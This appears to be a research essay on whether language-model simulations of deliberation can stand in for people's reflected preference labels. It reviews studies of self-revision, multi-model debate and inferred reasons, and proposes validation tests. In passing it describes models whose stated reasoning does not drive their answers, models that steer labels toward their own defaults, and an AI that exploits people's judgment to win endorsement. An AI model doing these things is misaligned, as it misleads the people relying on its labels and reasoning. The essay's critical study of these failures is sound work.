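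The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues also tested two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but only on the maths task, where accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points. So we don't know whether current models would still make their film ratings worse.

### Revision as generating the answer again

Tao and colleagues call model reflection "conditioned re-generation". On their account, a model asked to reflect produces another answer much as it would if asked afresh, but with its first answer in the prompt, rather than looking for a mistake and repairing it.

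To test this, they ran each model ten times with its first answer in view and ten times without. On the maths task, four of the five models did about equally well both ways, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet did slightly worse when it could see its first answer. The wording of the models' explanations also moved closer to the average of their fresh answers, while people's did not. On the order-of-events task, Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% without, a small but statistically significant gain, although the text reports no significant improvement anywhere.

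Simply answering again doesn't fully explain the film ratings, because all five models' second ratings were significantly worse than fresh ones would be. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards the ratings they usually give. If a reviewer gave a film 10 and a model first estimates 9, a second pass that lowers the estimate to a more typical 8 raises the squared error from 1 to 4. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same losses.

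They also put the account in terms of information. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that a model gives the correct answer on the first and second pass, the information gained is

$$\Delta I = \log_2 \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

A fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75 is a loss of about 0.09 bits. As Tao and colleagues point out, this only restates the change on another scale. Their stronger claim is that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. I doubt this holds in general, because people who revise their own answers have no outside information either, yet someone who rereads a review can notice a sentence she skimmed the first time. The result shows that these models, with these prompts, made poor use of a second reading. A better model might use one as people did.

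On the maths task, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly distinguish their errors from their correct answers. On the film task, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. The researchers then told the models whether each maths answer was correct, without giving the solution. With four options, a model that rules out its wrong answer and guesses will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its errors and Claude-3.5-Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o only matched the guessing rate, and the other two corrected 17%. Models therefore often failed to find the right answer even when told that theirs was wrong.

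Models mostly improved people's film ratings when they revised them, but mostly made other models' ratings worse. Tao and colleagues explain that people's first ratings were less accurate, so pulling them towards the model's usual ratings happened to reduce the error. Having a model revise human preference labels could likewise improve their average accuracy while erasing whatever made an annotator's judgment different from the model's.

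### What a better film rating would show

In the film task, the right answer is the rating the reviewer gave with the review. An annotator who gets closer to it has become better at working out someone else's recorded verdict. That skill helps in simulating Nora, but the verdict itself may have been hasty. Suppose a reviewer gives a film 9 on the night she sees it but would give it 6 after thinking about the plot for a week. An idealized label would be 6, but under the study's scoring, a revision from 9 to 6 would be a serious error.

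So we can't conclude from the models' losses that their second ratings were further from what the reviewers would have thought on reflection, or from the human gains that people's second ratings were closer. Still, a review gives a model several paragraphs of evidence about what the reviewer thinks. If a second pass makes the model worse at inferring a judgment she has already made, we have little reason to trust it to infer what she would conclude on reflection.

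### Replaying two experts' disagreements

A fairer comparison would use judgments that real people reached by discussing their disagreements. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on such judgments from a tutoring project. Two experts separately labelled 825 of the tutors' remarks to students as, for example, "giving a hint" or "restating". They disagreed on 336 and settled each one through discussion.

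In a preliminary study, the researchers tried to reproduce the outcomes with two agents run on GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when they published in September 2026. Each agent started with one expert's original label, and the pair had up to ten rounds to agree. In one version, the agents also received personas drawn from the experts' doctoral theses. The agents reached the experts' real consensus in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without.

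If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, picking between the two at random would be right half the time, and neither result differs clearly from that. The experts may sometimes have agreed on a third label, which would lower the random baseline and make the simulation look slightly better. He and colleagues also counted debates that never reached agreement as wrong, which affected 36 cases with personas and 38 without. Among debates that did reach agreement, the simulated label matched the experts' final label about 53% of the time with personas and 59% without. The two versions differ by only about 15 cases, which is weak evidence that the personas did any harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

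These labels classify what a tutor did and do not record a preference. The task still resembles deliberation about preferences, because reasonable people began with different judgments, exchanged reasons and changed their minds. If a developer already knew both initial judgments, the simulated discussion would have added almost nothing to their knowledge of the experts' final judgments.

The agents did no better without the experts' labels. GPT-4o labelled all 825 items once under each persona, matching the consensus on 40.2% of them under one and 41.3% under the other. The two personas disagreed on only 110 items, compared with 336 for the experts. After debating those 110, the agents matched the consensus on 21.8% of them. Accuracy over the whole set was then 41.3%, the same as for the better persona alone.

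Asking the experts did help. In the main study, they labelled 120 contested items and explained their reasons, and a model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. Models following the new instructions matched the experts' consensus on 64.9% of a separate set of items, compared with 57.8% for instructions the experts had revised over six months. In the preliminary work, three attempts to have a model improve the instructions without expert labels reduced accuracy from 55.0% to between 48.7% and 51.5%. The tests used different items, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit Tao and colleagues' advice to give a reviser an independent source of information about its errors.

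### Reasoning that departs from stated values

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether a model that reasons about values before it answers follows the values it states. The test used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. The model first stated, for each of ten basic values such as security, tradition and achievement, whether good advice should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote its advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. A second model identified which values the advice supported.

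The researchers measured the match with an F1 score, where random labels score about 0.3. On a common set of about 500 situations, deliberation lowered the match in three of the four models. The score fell from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, from 0.477 to 0.432 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.442 to 0.399 for Qwen3-8B. It rose from 0.477 to 0.498 for Gemini-3-Flash. Values such as achievement and power often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but were missing from its advice.

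Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning principled reasoning that the model does not act on. But a lower match could instead reflect learning, because the stated values came from a quick questionnaire, and a person who thinks about a particular case may find good reason to depart from her answers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no independent measure of good advice. Either way, a developer should not assume that the values in a model's reasoning determined the label that follows.

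The same researchers also developed a critique and revision method that worked. One model listed the discrepancies between the finished advice and the stated values, and another rewrote the advice to remove them. GPT-4o's match with the stated values rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after two. Revising only the reasoning had almost no effect. The method and the final scoring used the same tool to detect values, which favours the rewritten advice, but blind human judges also preferred that advice in about two-thirds of the cases where they had a preference.

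This success is consistent with the failures in the film task, because the reviser had an explicit target and a separate check of how far the text fell short of it. Constitutional AI also gives the model a written standard. Critique and revision can bring a text into line with such a standard, but they produce Nora's label only if the standard is her own, which a general principle about long-term interests is not.

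### Who speaks first

Instead of criticising itself, a model can exchange criticism with other models, whose tendencies at least differ from its own. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated for up to four rounds over who was to blame.

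When the models gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round on 66% of disputes in this format. When they spoke in turn, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% if Claude went first, but only 40% if GPT-4.1 did.

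GPT-4.1 was therefore the least likely to change its verdict in one format and the most easily swayed in the other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it by 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a verdict 20% of the time, one earlier vote for it would raise that to about 70%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which is practically no effect. The agents in Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues drifted without hearing anyone else, whereas here a single earlier verdict was often enough to sway a model.

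The order also affected who received the blame. In three-way debates that GPT-4.1 opened and Claude closed, over 70% of disputes ended with the verdict that the writer had done nothing wrong, which is GPT-4.1's usual answer. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Instructions describing a debate also seem to have changed Gemini's verdicts before it saw another verdict. It cleared the writer in about 27% of disputes when it judged alone, but in 51% or 52% with those instructions.

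Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that newer models have overtaken these three. They also ran each experiment only once, as they acknowledge, so a particular dispute might turn out differently if rerun, but the overall pattern comes from more than 30,000 debates. A developer who has two models debate Nora's comparison should run the debate in both orders. If the label changes with which model opens, the debate is no evidence of what Nora would conclude.

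### Reasons inferred from a label

All these procedures could use people's reasons for their choices if datasets recorded them, but most contain only the label. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, try to recover the missing reasons. They give a reasoning model an item that people have rated, such as a short story, along with the rating instructions. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a rating sixteen times, and the researchers keep only the first piece of reasoning whose rating equals the human one.

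The retained reasoning has two uses. Small models are trained on it, and a model summarises it into clearer rating instructions. Kendall's tau measures how closely a model's ranking of items matches people's. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Over eight rating tasks, training on the reasoning raised one small model's average tau from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone left it at 0.191. The rewritten instructions raised the average for four large models from 0.316 to 0.361 and made those models agree more with one another.

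The method did worst at judging how engaging a story is, which Zhang and colleagues call a more subjective measure. Training lowered tau from 0.275 to 0.048 with reasoning from one model and to 0.179 with reasoning from another. They suspect there were too few good examples. Another possibility is that people find stories engaging for varied, personal reasons that a model is less likely to guess.

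The gains are real, but they don't show that the model has found out how anyone thought. The filter checks only the final rating. Suppose a model rated stories on a five-point scale entirely at random. The chance that at least one of sixteen attempts would match the human rating is

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$$

The researchers would then have "matching" reasoning for 97% of the stories, none of it connected to the raters. Real models do much better than random guessing, but the calculation shows that a match alone proves little. Many of the ratings also combine several people's scores, so there is often no single rater whose reasoning a model could match.

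In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues also gave a model the human rating in advance, asked it to justify that rating, and used the justifications to rewrite the instructions. Compared with using reasons the model reached independently, the results were somewhat worse for stories and about as good for chatbot replies and news summaries. Reasons that a model makes up to fit a known answer can thus be nearly as useful as independent ones, so a useful reason is not a sign that the model has recovered the rater's original thinking. Zhang and colleagues say that testing whether the reasoning is valid was beyond the scope of their work, although in their conclusion they call it a "high-fidelity" proxy for how human judges reason.

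A model asked to explain why Nora chose A might write that A is warmer and that Daniel needs comfort, when her actual reason was that people in his position have usually made up their minds. Both reasons lead to A, so the filter would accept either. But they lead to different choices on a new pair, in which one reply brusquely tells Daniel to go ahead and resign and the other warmly urges him to wait. Nora's reason favours the first reply, while the invented one favours the second. A dataset that stored the invented reason would therefore misrepresent how she would judge the new pair, even though that reason fits her original label.

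Zhang and colleagues suggest that future annotators could read several candidate explanations and select the one closest to their own thinking. This would take less effort than writing reasons from scratch, and it would involve the person again. But Nora, like Wu's annotators, might accept a well-written explanation that isn't hers, so it would be safer to have her write her own sentence first.

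## Testing whether a stable label comes from the person

If Nora writes down her own reasons, a developer can compare them with a simulated label. Most of the research on the six methods did not include this comparison. The table shows what the person and the model each contribute to each method, and what kind of stability the researchers showed.

| Method | The person's part | The model's part | Stability shown |
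|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph | Answers an interview, approves a values card, votes on stories | Interviews, words the cards, groups the values, writes the stories | Voters mostly agreed with one another about each pair; nobody voted again later |
| Reflective dialogue | Explains examples, responds to suggestions | Suggests features, then predicts the person's labels | The person's own word that her definition has settled; no later retest |
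| Hindsight simulation | Nothing in training; 200 shoppers tried the finished chatbots | Plays the customer, writes the outcome, gives the label | Shoppers' ratings of the hindsight chatbot held up when they learned one fact, minutes later |
| Trustee prompts | Nothing, since the voters are invented | Writes the biographies, scores each policy | None measured; the temperature setting makes reruns nearly identical |
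| Simulated panels | A few facts about a real citizen, or nothing | Writes the discussion and every private vote | Debates and solitary monologues ended in similar places, but all six simulated panels reached the opposite verdict from the real one |
| Critique and revision | A first label at most | Criticises and revises the label, or supplies reasons for it | Over ten runs, second answers were mostly about as good as fresh ones on maths and worse on film ratings |

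Blair and colleagues came closest to checking whether each reward model was faithful to the person, because they compared it with that participant's own labels. But participants gave those labels after hearing the model's suggestions. In the full design, the dialogue moves on once the person confirms that her definition is stable, and the design includes no later session to check whether she was right.

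### Why repeat stability proves little

A program that prints A for everybody will print A for Nora in each of a thousand runs, although it uses no information about her. If 60% of people would choose A after real reflection, the program's label is also correct for 60% of people.

A repeat rate should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a simulation gives A for 90 people in 100, two runs that assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree for 82% of the people (0.9² + 0.1²). A repeat rate of 95% is therefore only 13 percentage points above chance.

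Sometimes a high repeat rate is a bad sign. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a few traits fit many people, so they don't count it as an error when a model elaborates the same short description twice and produces two people who contradict each other. Three sentences about Nora would fit some people who favour A and others who favour B. If a simulator returns B every time from those sentences, its output is more certain than the information justifies.

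### Where the variation comes from

A more informative approach is to vary the people, the models and the procedure, and measure how much the label changes with each. Let *L* be 1 when the label is A and 0 when it is B. Over many people, models, protocols and runs, the variance of *L* splits into parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = V_{\text{person}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{protocol}} + V_{\text{chance}} + V_{\text{mixed}}$$

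The person's share is the variation between people that shows up whichever model or protocol the developer uses. If this share is large, the labels depend consistently on people's details. The labels may still be wrong, because every model might produce the same stereotyped label from a voter's party.

The model's share reflects how much more often some models give A than others, regardless of the person. It is the most direct measure of steering by the models' default stances.

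The protocol's share of the variation comes from the wording of the prompt, the order of the arguments and the number of rounds. In Jang and colleagues' debates, for example, one line restating an agent's position prevented most changes of side. Some of this variation is desirable, since a protocol that supplies true and relevant facts should change some labels.

The chance share is the variation that remains when the developer repeats a run with everything else fixed. Setting the temperature to zero reduces it but doesn't make the label more accurate. The mixed term covers effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as two models producing opposite conclusions from the same biography.

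These shares depend on the sample. If a developer tests only people who agree with one another, the person's share will be small even for a perfect simulator. For the program that always prints A, the total variance is zero, so the shares are undefined.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, 100 people reflect on Daniel's question without a model's help, and 60 conclude A. A simulation gives A for 90 of the 100, and a second run gives the same label as the first for 95. The simulated label matches the person's own conclusion for 62.

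To see what 62 is worth, suppose the developer shuffles the simulated labels among the people. The expected agreement is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The totals also limit agreement to 70%, which would require all 60 people who conclude A to receive an A and all 10 simulated Bs to go to people who conclude B. The simulation's agreement is therefore 4 percentage points above that of a random shuffle, out of a possible 12. The simulated labels break down as follows.

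| | Person concludes A | Person concludes B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation gives A | 56 | 34 |
| Simulation gives B | 4 | 6 |

The simulation identifies only 6 of the 40 people who conclude B. Its labels contain some information about individuals, because 6 of its 10 Bs are correct, and shuffling the labels among people would make an average of 4 correct. But the program that always prints A would match 60 people, just two fewer than the simulation.

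Even the small gain over a shuffle is uncertain. With 100 people, about 15% of random shuffles would produce at least 62 matches, but with 400 people and the same proportions, fewer than 1% would do as well. So a developer would need several hundred people to establish an effect of this size.

Suppose a second model is just as repeatable but gives A for only 35 people. The two models can agree on at most 45 people (35 As and 10 Bs), so they give opposite labels to at least 55, and one of the models must be wrong about each of those people. The developer can learn this without asking anyone to reflect, but can't tell from it which model is wrong about which person.

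We pool the two models' labels to split the variance. Overall, 62.5% of the labels are A, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. The protocol was the same throughout, so its share of the variance can't be estimated.

| Source | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | (0.90 − 0.625)² = 0.076 | 32% |
| Chance | half the 5% of labels that change on a rerun = 0.025 | 11% |
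| Person, as both models read her | at most 0.35 − 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.035 | at most 15% |
| Person, as the models read her differently | the remainder, at least 0.099 | at least 42% |

With only the first model, the developer would have attributed 72% of the variance in its labels to differences between people, because the total variance is 0.09 and chance accounts for 0.025 of it. But comparing the two models shows that most of these apparent differences depend on which model reads the people's details.

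### Swapping the person and the model

A study can start with the tests that need no new participants. In one of these, the person-swap test, the developer keeps Daniel's question and both replies but replaces Nora's details with somebody else's. If the labels rarely change, the model is probably giving its default stance regardless of whose details it is given.

In the worked example, two people picked at random would reach different conclusions 48% of the time. The simulation gives them different labels only 18% of the time, and rerunning it for the same person changes the label 5% of the time. So the person's details affect the label somewhat, but much less than they should.

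The test is most useful for questions on which people disagree. Blair and colleagues measured agreement among participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.34 for respectful behaviour in the orchards and 0.46 for the driving dilemmas, so a swap could matter more in the orchard task.

A person-swap test can give a misleading result whether or not the labels change. They may change for a bad reason, such as a stereotype about the new person's age. The developer can check for this by also swapping details that shouldn't matter, such as a home town. The labels may also stay the same because the profiles are too short to tell people apart. Kang and colleagues recommend long life stories or samples of a person's own conversation, so Nora's past messages might work better than a list of facts about her.

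Next, the developer gives the same profiles and instructions to another model, ideally one with the opposite default stance on the question. If the labels for individual people stay the same, the first model's tendencies are a less likely explanation for them. If the labels change, as in the worked example, neither set should go into a dataset as a record of what people would conclude.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence about a label's source than disagreement, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Having one model correct the other can't replace comparing their answers. Tao and colleagues found that models revising one another's film ratings tended to move them towards their own usual answers, whereas human revisers rarely made answers worse overall on any task, even when the first answers were better than people's own. Models can also disagree because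 one is worse at the task, in which case the developer needs real people's conclusions to decide between them.

### Reversing the arguments

A label can pass both swaps and still depend on which side was argued better. To test this, the developer writes equally long and equally well-supported cases for A and B, and runs the simulation with each. This applies the idea of reversed stories, proposed for pairs of values in the moral graph, to whole deliberations. The developer should also vary the order of the arguments and which speaker the prompt attributes each one to.

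If the simulated Nora ends up agreeing with whichever argument came last, the protocol determined her label. But a label that never changes isn't necessarily better, because good arguments should sometimes change a person's mind. The developer can add a deliberately weak argument as a control. If a false claim about family leave changes the label as often as a true one, the simulation isn't responding to the quality of the reasons.

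The result depends on who writes the arguments. A model that leans towards B may write a weak case for A, which will make B seem to withstand criticism. People who hold each view should write or at least check the case for it. The result can also be misleading if the arguments have no effect, as the sealed monologues suggested, so the developer should include a run without arguments.

### Comparing the simulation with people who reflect

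The first three tests can expose a bad label, but they can't show that a label that passes them is right about Nora. Testing that requires some people to do the reflecting themselves. The developer collects their details and runs the simulation before they start, so their conclusions can't influence it. They then get a week to reflect, with checked facts and material from both sides but no help from the model under test. At the end they choose A or B, and after a stated interval they choose again.

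This comparison checks whether a simulation that is stable and sensitive to personal details could still be wrong. The simulation has to beat shuffled labels, the program that always prints A, and a rule that repeats each person's first answer. Like the test of Leike's proposal, the study needs questions on which many people change their minds.

Several things can make the result misleading. The people who finish a week of reflection may be more patient than those who drop out. If a model wrote the background material, it may have influenced people in the same direction as the simulation. A developer might also report only that the totals match, and not how many individual labels do.

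People's own inconsistency limits the score too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when the original preference was strong ("much better") and 58.6% when it was slight. In some of the comparisons that didn't match, people may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching to the other reply. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 77% for the overall rate, but the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part.

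The same paper trained a model that predicted people's preferences with 72.8% accuracy. The researchers tested it only on strong preferences, so the right comparison is with people's own score on those, 73.9%, rather than their lower overall score. Leaving out slight preferences makes sense for a clean test, but close calls matter a great deal for idealized labels, because an hour's thought seems most likely to change those answers.

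A retest rate of 68% does not mean that no simulator can score higher. Suppose that on every comparison a person picks her usual favourite with probability *q*. She then repeats herself with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. A simulator that always named her usual favourite would match 80% of her choices. But suppose instead that she has firm views on 36% of the comparisons and picks at random on the rest. She would again repeat herself 68% of the time, and no simulator could match more than 68% of her choices. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 68% and 80%, and a developer needs more than two sessions per person to find out where.

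These figures come from quick judgments. A week of reflection might make people more consistent, or it might make them more aware of how close the question is. The study of Daniel's question therefore needs its own retest. The 70% limit in the worked example assumed that people's conclusions were fixed, and it would be lower if many of them changed their answers.

### Blind endorsement with decoys

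In the last test, people judge the reasoning simulated for them. The developer shows Nora four short statements, each with a verdict and reasons. One comes from the simulation of Nora and another from the simulation of a different participant. The third is the model's answer when it is given no profile. The fourth has the same verdict as Nora's simulation but uses reasons generated for somebody else. She rates how well each statement expresses what she thinks, without knowing where it came from.

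Suppose 80% of participants accept the statement written for them and 72% accept one written for a stranger. Only 8 points of that endorsement depend on whom the statement was written for, and the rest could come from agreeable prose. Without the strangers' statements as decoys, the developer would see only the 80%. Because of choice blindness, participants should also write a sentence of their own before they read the four statements.

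Good decoys are difficult to make. If a statement mentions a sick mother, Nora will recognise herself regardless of the verdict, so the developer has to remove biographical details. If the decoys are too similar to the real statement, she can't tell them apart even when the simulation is good. Klingefjord and colleagues had a version of this problem when they mixed in values cards from other questions. Their software chose the six cards each participant saw partly for closeness to the participant's own value, which makes it less surprising that participants picked cards from both sources equally often.

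Even if Nora clearly prefers her own statement, this shows only that she recognises her current view in it. The label is supposed to record what she would think after a week, so participants in the held-out study should take this test after they have reflected.

### How a judge that follows the majority can pass

Developers often use a simpler test, in which they check whether a model agrees with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) provides a careful version. The procedure draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

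A model can pass this test without representing the minority. Suppose that on every question 60% of annotators choose one reply and 40% the other, with the more popular reply varying from question to question. Two random annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a judge that always picks the more popular reply agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time. Adding that judge to the panel therefore increases agreement, even though it is usually wrong about Nora if she is usually in the minority.

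Omar and colleagues simulated this situation with two groups of annotators with different views. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. The test is meant to measure whether a model preserves what annotators have in common, so the researchers don't consider this a defect. For studies of different perspectives, they offer two variants. One runs the test separately within each group, and the other fails models that increase agreement too much as well as those that reduce it.

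The second variant would matter in practice. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and under their default prompt the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Agreement in the panel rose in 49 of those 71. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. This is reasonable if every item has one correct label. But if the aim is to record what different people would conclude, the rise in agreement may mean that the model has removed real differences.

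When people agree too little with each other, even a judge that answers at random can pass the test. In the experiments, this happened only when human agreement was below about 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. So the test is least informative for data like preference labels.

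A model can also agree with people while ignoring some of the distinctions they make. In the 2026 paper *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, researchers first used a language model as one of two annotators on a five-level scale. It agreed with the human annotator about where a correction begins more often than two humans later agreed with each other. But over fifty judgments it used only three of the five labels, while one human used four and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the model with a person. Fifty judgments is a small sample, but an agreement score can hide unused labels, and checking for them takes minutes.

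### Whether a good assistant makes a poor stand-in

The models in most of these experiments are assistants that developers have already tuned on human preferences. This may make them worse at imitating people, because what people like to read from an assistant is often not what they would write themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show how the difference arises. If a model starts out matching the distribution of human responses *p*ₕ, the standard training objective aims for

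$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_H(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, β controls how strongly training follows the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people would give Daniel practical advice and 60% would offer warm support, and raters prefer the practical advice by enough to make *r*/β one unit higher. Training multiplies the weight of the practical advice by *e*, about 2.7, and its share rises from 40% to 64%. Only a reward that rates all human responses equally leaves the distribution unchanged.

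A model that starts out different from people could move closer to them, but only if the reward happens to correct exactly those differences. Yuan and colleagues looked for this in three preference datasets and found no consistent evidence of it.

They also trained two small open models on answers that people had written and voted on. The more heavily they weighted popular answers, the lower the probability the models assigned to human answers outside the training data. Weighting unpopular answers more heavily or assigning weights at random had the same effect. This drop in probability therefore comes from uneven weighting itself, not from anything specific to people's preferences.

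Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations. They compared base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, with tuned versions of the same models. The base models predicted people's next messages better and came closer to the variety of real speech, though they sometimes wandered off topic. The best results came from having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without editing it.

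This is good evidence that tuned assistants are poor models of how people write, but weaker evidence about labels, because a model could write nothing like Nora and still predict which reply she would choose. Neither study tested conclusions after reflection, and both used open models far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, the agents in Jang and colleagues' surveys gave much more uniform opinions than real Koreans did, so the loss of variety may extend beyond style.

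A developer can test whether tuning causes the error by including a base model in the model swap. If the base model's labels match the held-out people better than the tuned version's do, tuning is a likely cause. Telling the assistant to play a persona is unlikely to be enough to correct the error. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, persona prompts changed the average style but recovered less of the variation among people answering the same question, while training directly on human responses recovered the most.

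### If real reflection also depends on its path

The study treats what people conclude after a week as the standard, but they might have reached different conclusions after a different week. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on preference construction, some of which Blair and colleagues also drew on. This research suggests that even choosing can change a preference. After people pick one of two options, they often come to value it more and the other less, mostly when their first preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, rather than trying to match preferences as if they were fixed.

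If they are right, there may be no single conclusion that Nora would reach, because her conclusion would depend on how she deliberated. It would then be unfair to fault a simulation for reaching different conclusions under different protocols.

The study can measure how much people's answers depend on the route. The developer randomly assigns participants to two reasonable forms of reflection, such as reading alone and talking with a human facilitator. If 60% choose A after one and 58% after the other, the route makes little difference to the total, although it may still have changed some individuals' answers. If the figures are 60% and 35%, a single label would misrepresent many people, and the dataset should record how the answer depends on the route. The simulation should then show the same dependence. If people hardly differ between the two routes, their path dependence can't justify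 a simulation whose answers change with the wording of a prompt.

This research also complicates the advice to have Nora write her own view first. Doing so protects her from the model's suggestions, but it may make her stick to a hasty choice. Researchers could measure that effect by asking only half of the participants to write their views first.

### When the label should differ from the person's conclusion

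The other objection is that an idealized label isn't a forecast. Nora might reflect for a week and still rely on a false belief about family leave, or be too tired to think clearly. If a simulation corrected her mistake, its conclusion would differ from hers, and the held-out comparison would count the correction as an error.

This can happen, but as a general defence it would excuse any mismatch, so the developer has to say in advance which mistakes the simulation is supposed to correct. Suppose the simulation gives B to 34 people who conclude A. If most of them wrongly believed that employers never grant leave, and people with accurate beliefs rarely disagree with the simulation, it may well be improving on their conclusions. If disagreements are equally common among the well informed, and in nearly all of them the simulation gives the model's default stance, steering is the better explanation.

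The developer can also show Nora the correction. If she understands it and still prefers A, Yudkowsky's rule for helping other people seems right for a label attributed to her, and B can go into the dataset only as advice.

Some disagreements will involve no factual mistake, and Nora will be unable to give her acceptance. For these, the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests looking at how a conclusion came about. His essay *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes legitimacy as an alternative to, or a variation of, coherent extrapolated volition. He starts with endorsement, where Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt it once she learned what it was. But an AI system that searched for whatever people would endorse most would probably find and exploit flaws in their judgment. Demski therefore distinguishes what people do endorse from what they should endorse, and calls the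 latter "legitimacy".

Demski doesn't think a short definition will capture legitimacy. His long list of possible signs includes credible assumptions, reasoning that nobody has steered toward a chosen conclusion, fair consideration of rival hypotheses, and a chance for the people concerned to object. Feedback that an AI system gets by manipulating people is illegitimate, and the system should learn to disregard it. People and AI systems would refine the standard together. Demski hopes this can work if an approximately legitimate process tends to correct its own errors.

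This offers an answer to both objections for preference labels. Two routes may lead Nora to different conclusions and both be proper, but a third route, in which a model hid every fact that favoured A, would be improper even if she was happy with the result. Several of the tests check for signs on Demski's list. Reversed arguments present both sides, a second model provides a partly independent line of reasoning, and the held-out study validates the method on cases where people can check it. His warning about endorsement also applies to the decoy test. Developers should use that test to audit labels, not as a training target, because a model trained to score well on it could learn to write statements that anyone would accept as their own.

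Legitimacy still can't replace the comparison with real people. A transcript may show every virtue on the list even if the deliberation had no effect on the verdict. It is also unclear whether people would agree on what counts as legitimate. One commenter on the essay argues that human values are underdetermined, so slightly different starting points can lead to different resolutions of the same inner conflict, and that ideas of legitimacy have the same problem. The commenter advises making changes gradually, each acceptable by the standards people have at the time. In Nora's case, that would mean showing her one proposed correction at a time, with the reason for it, and keeping her original answer in the record.
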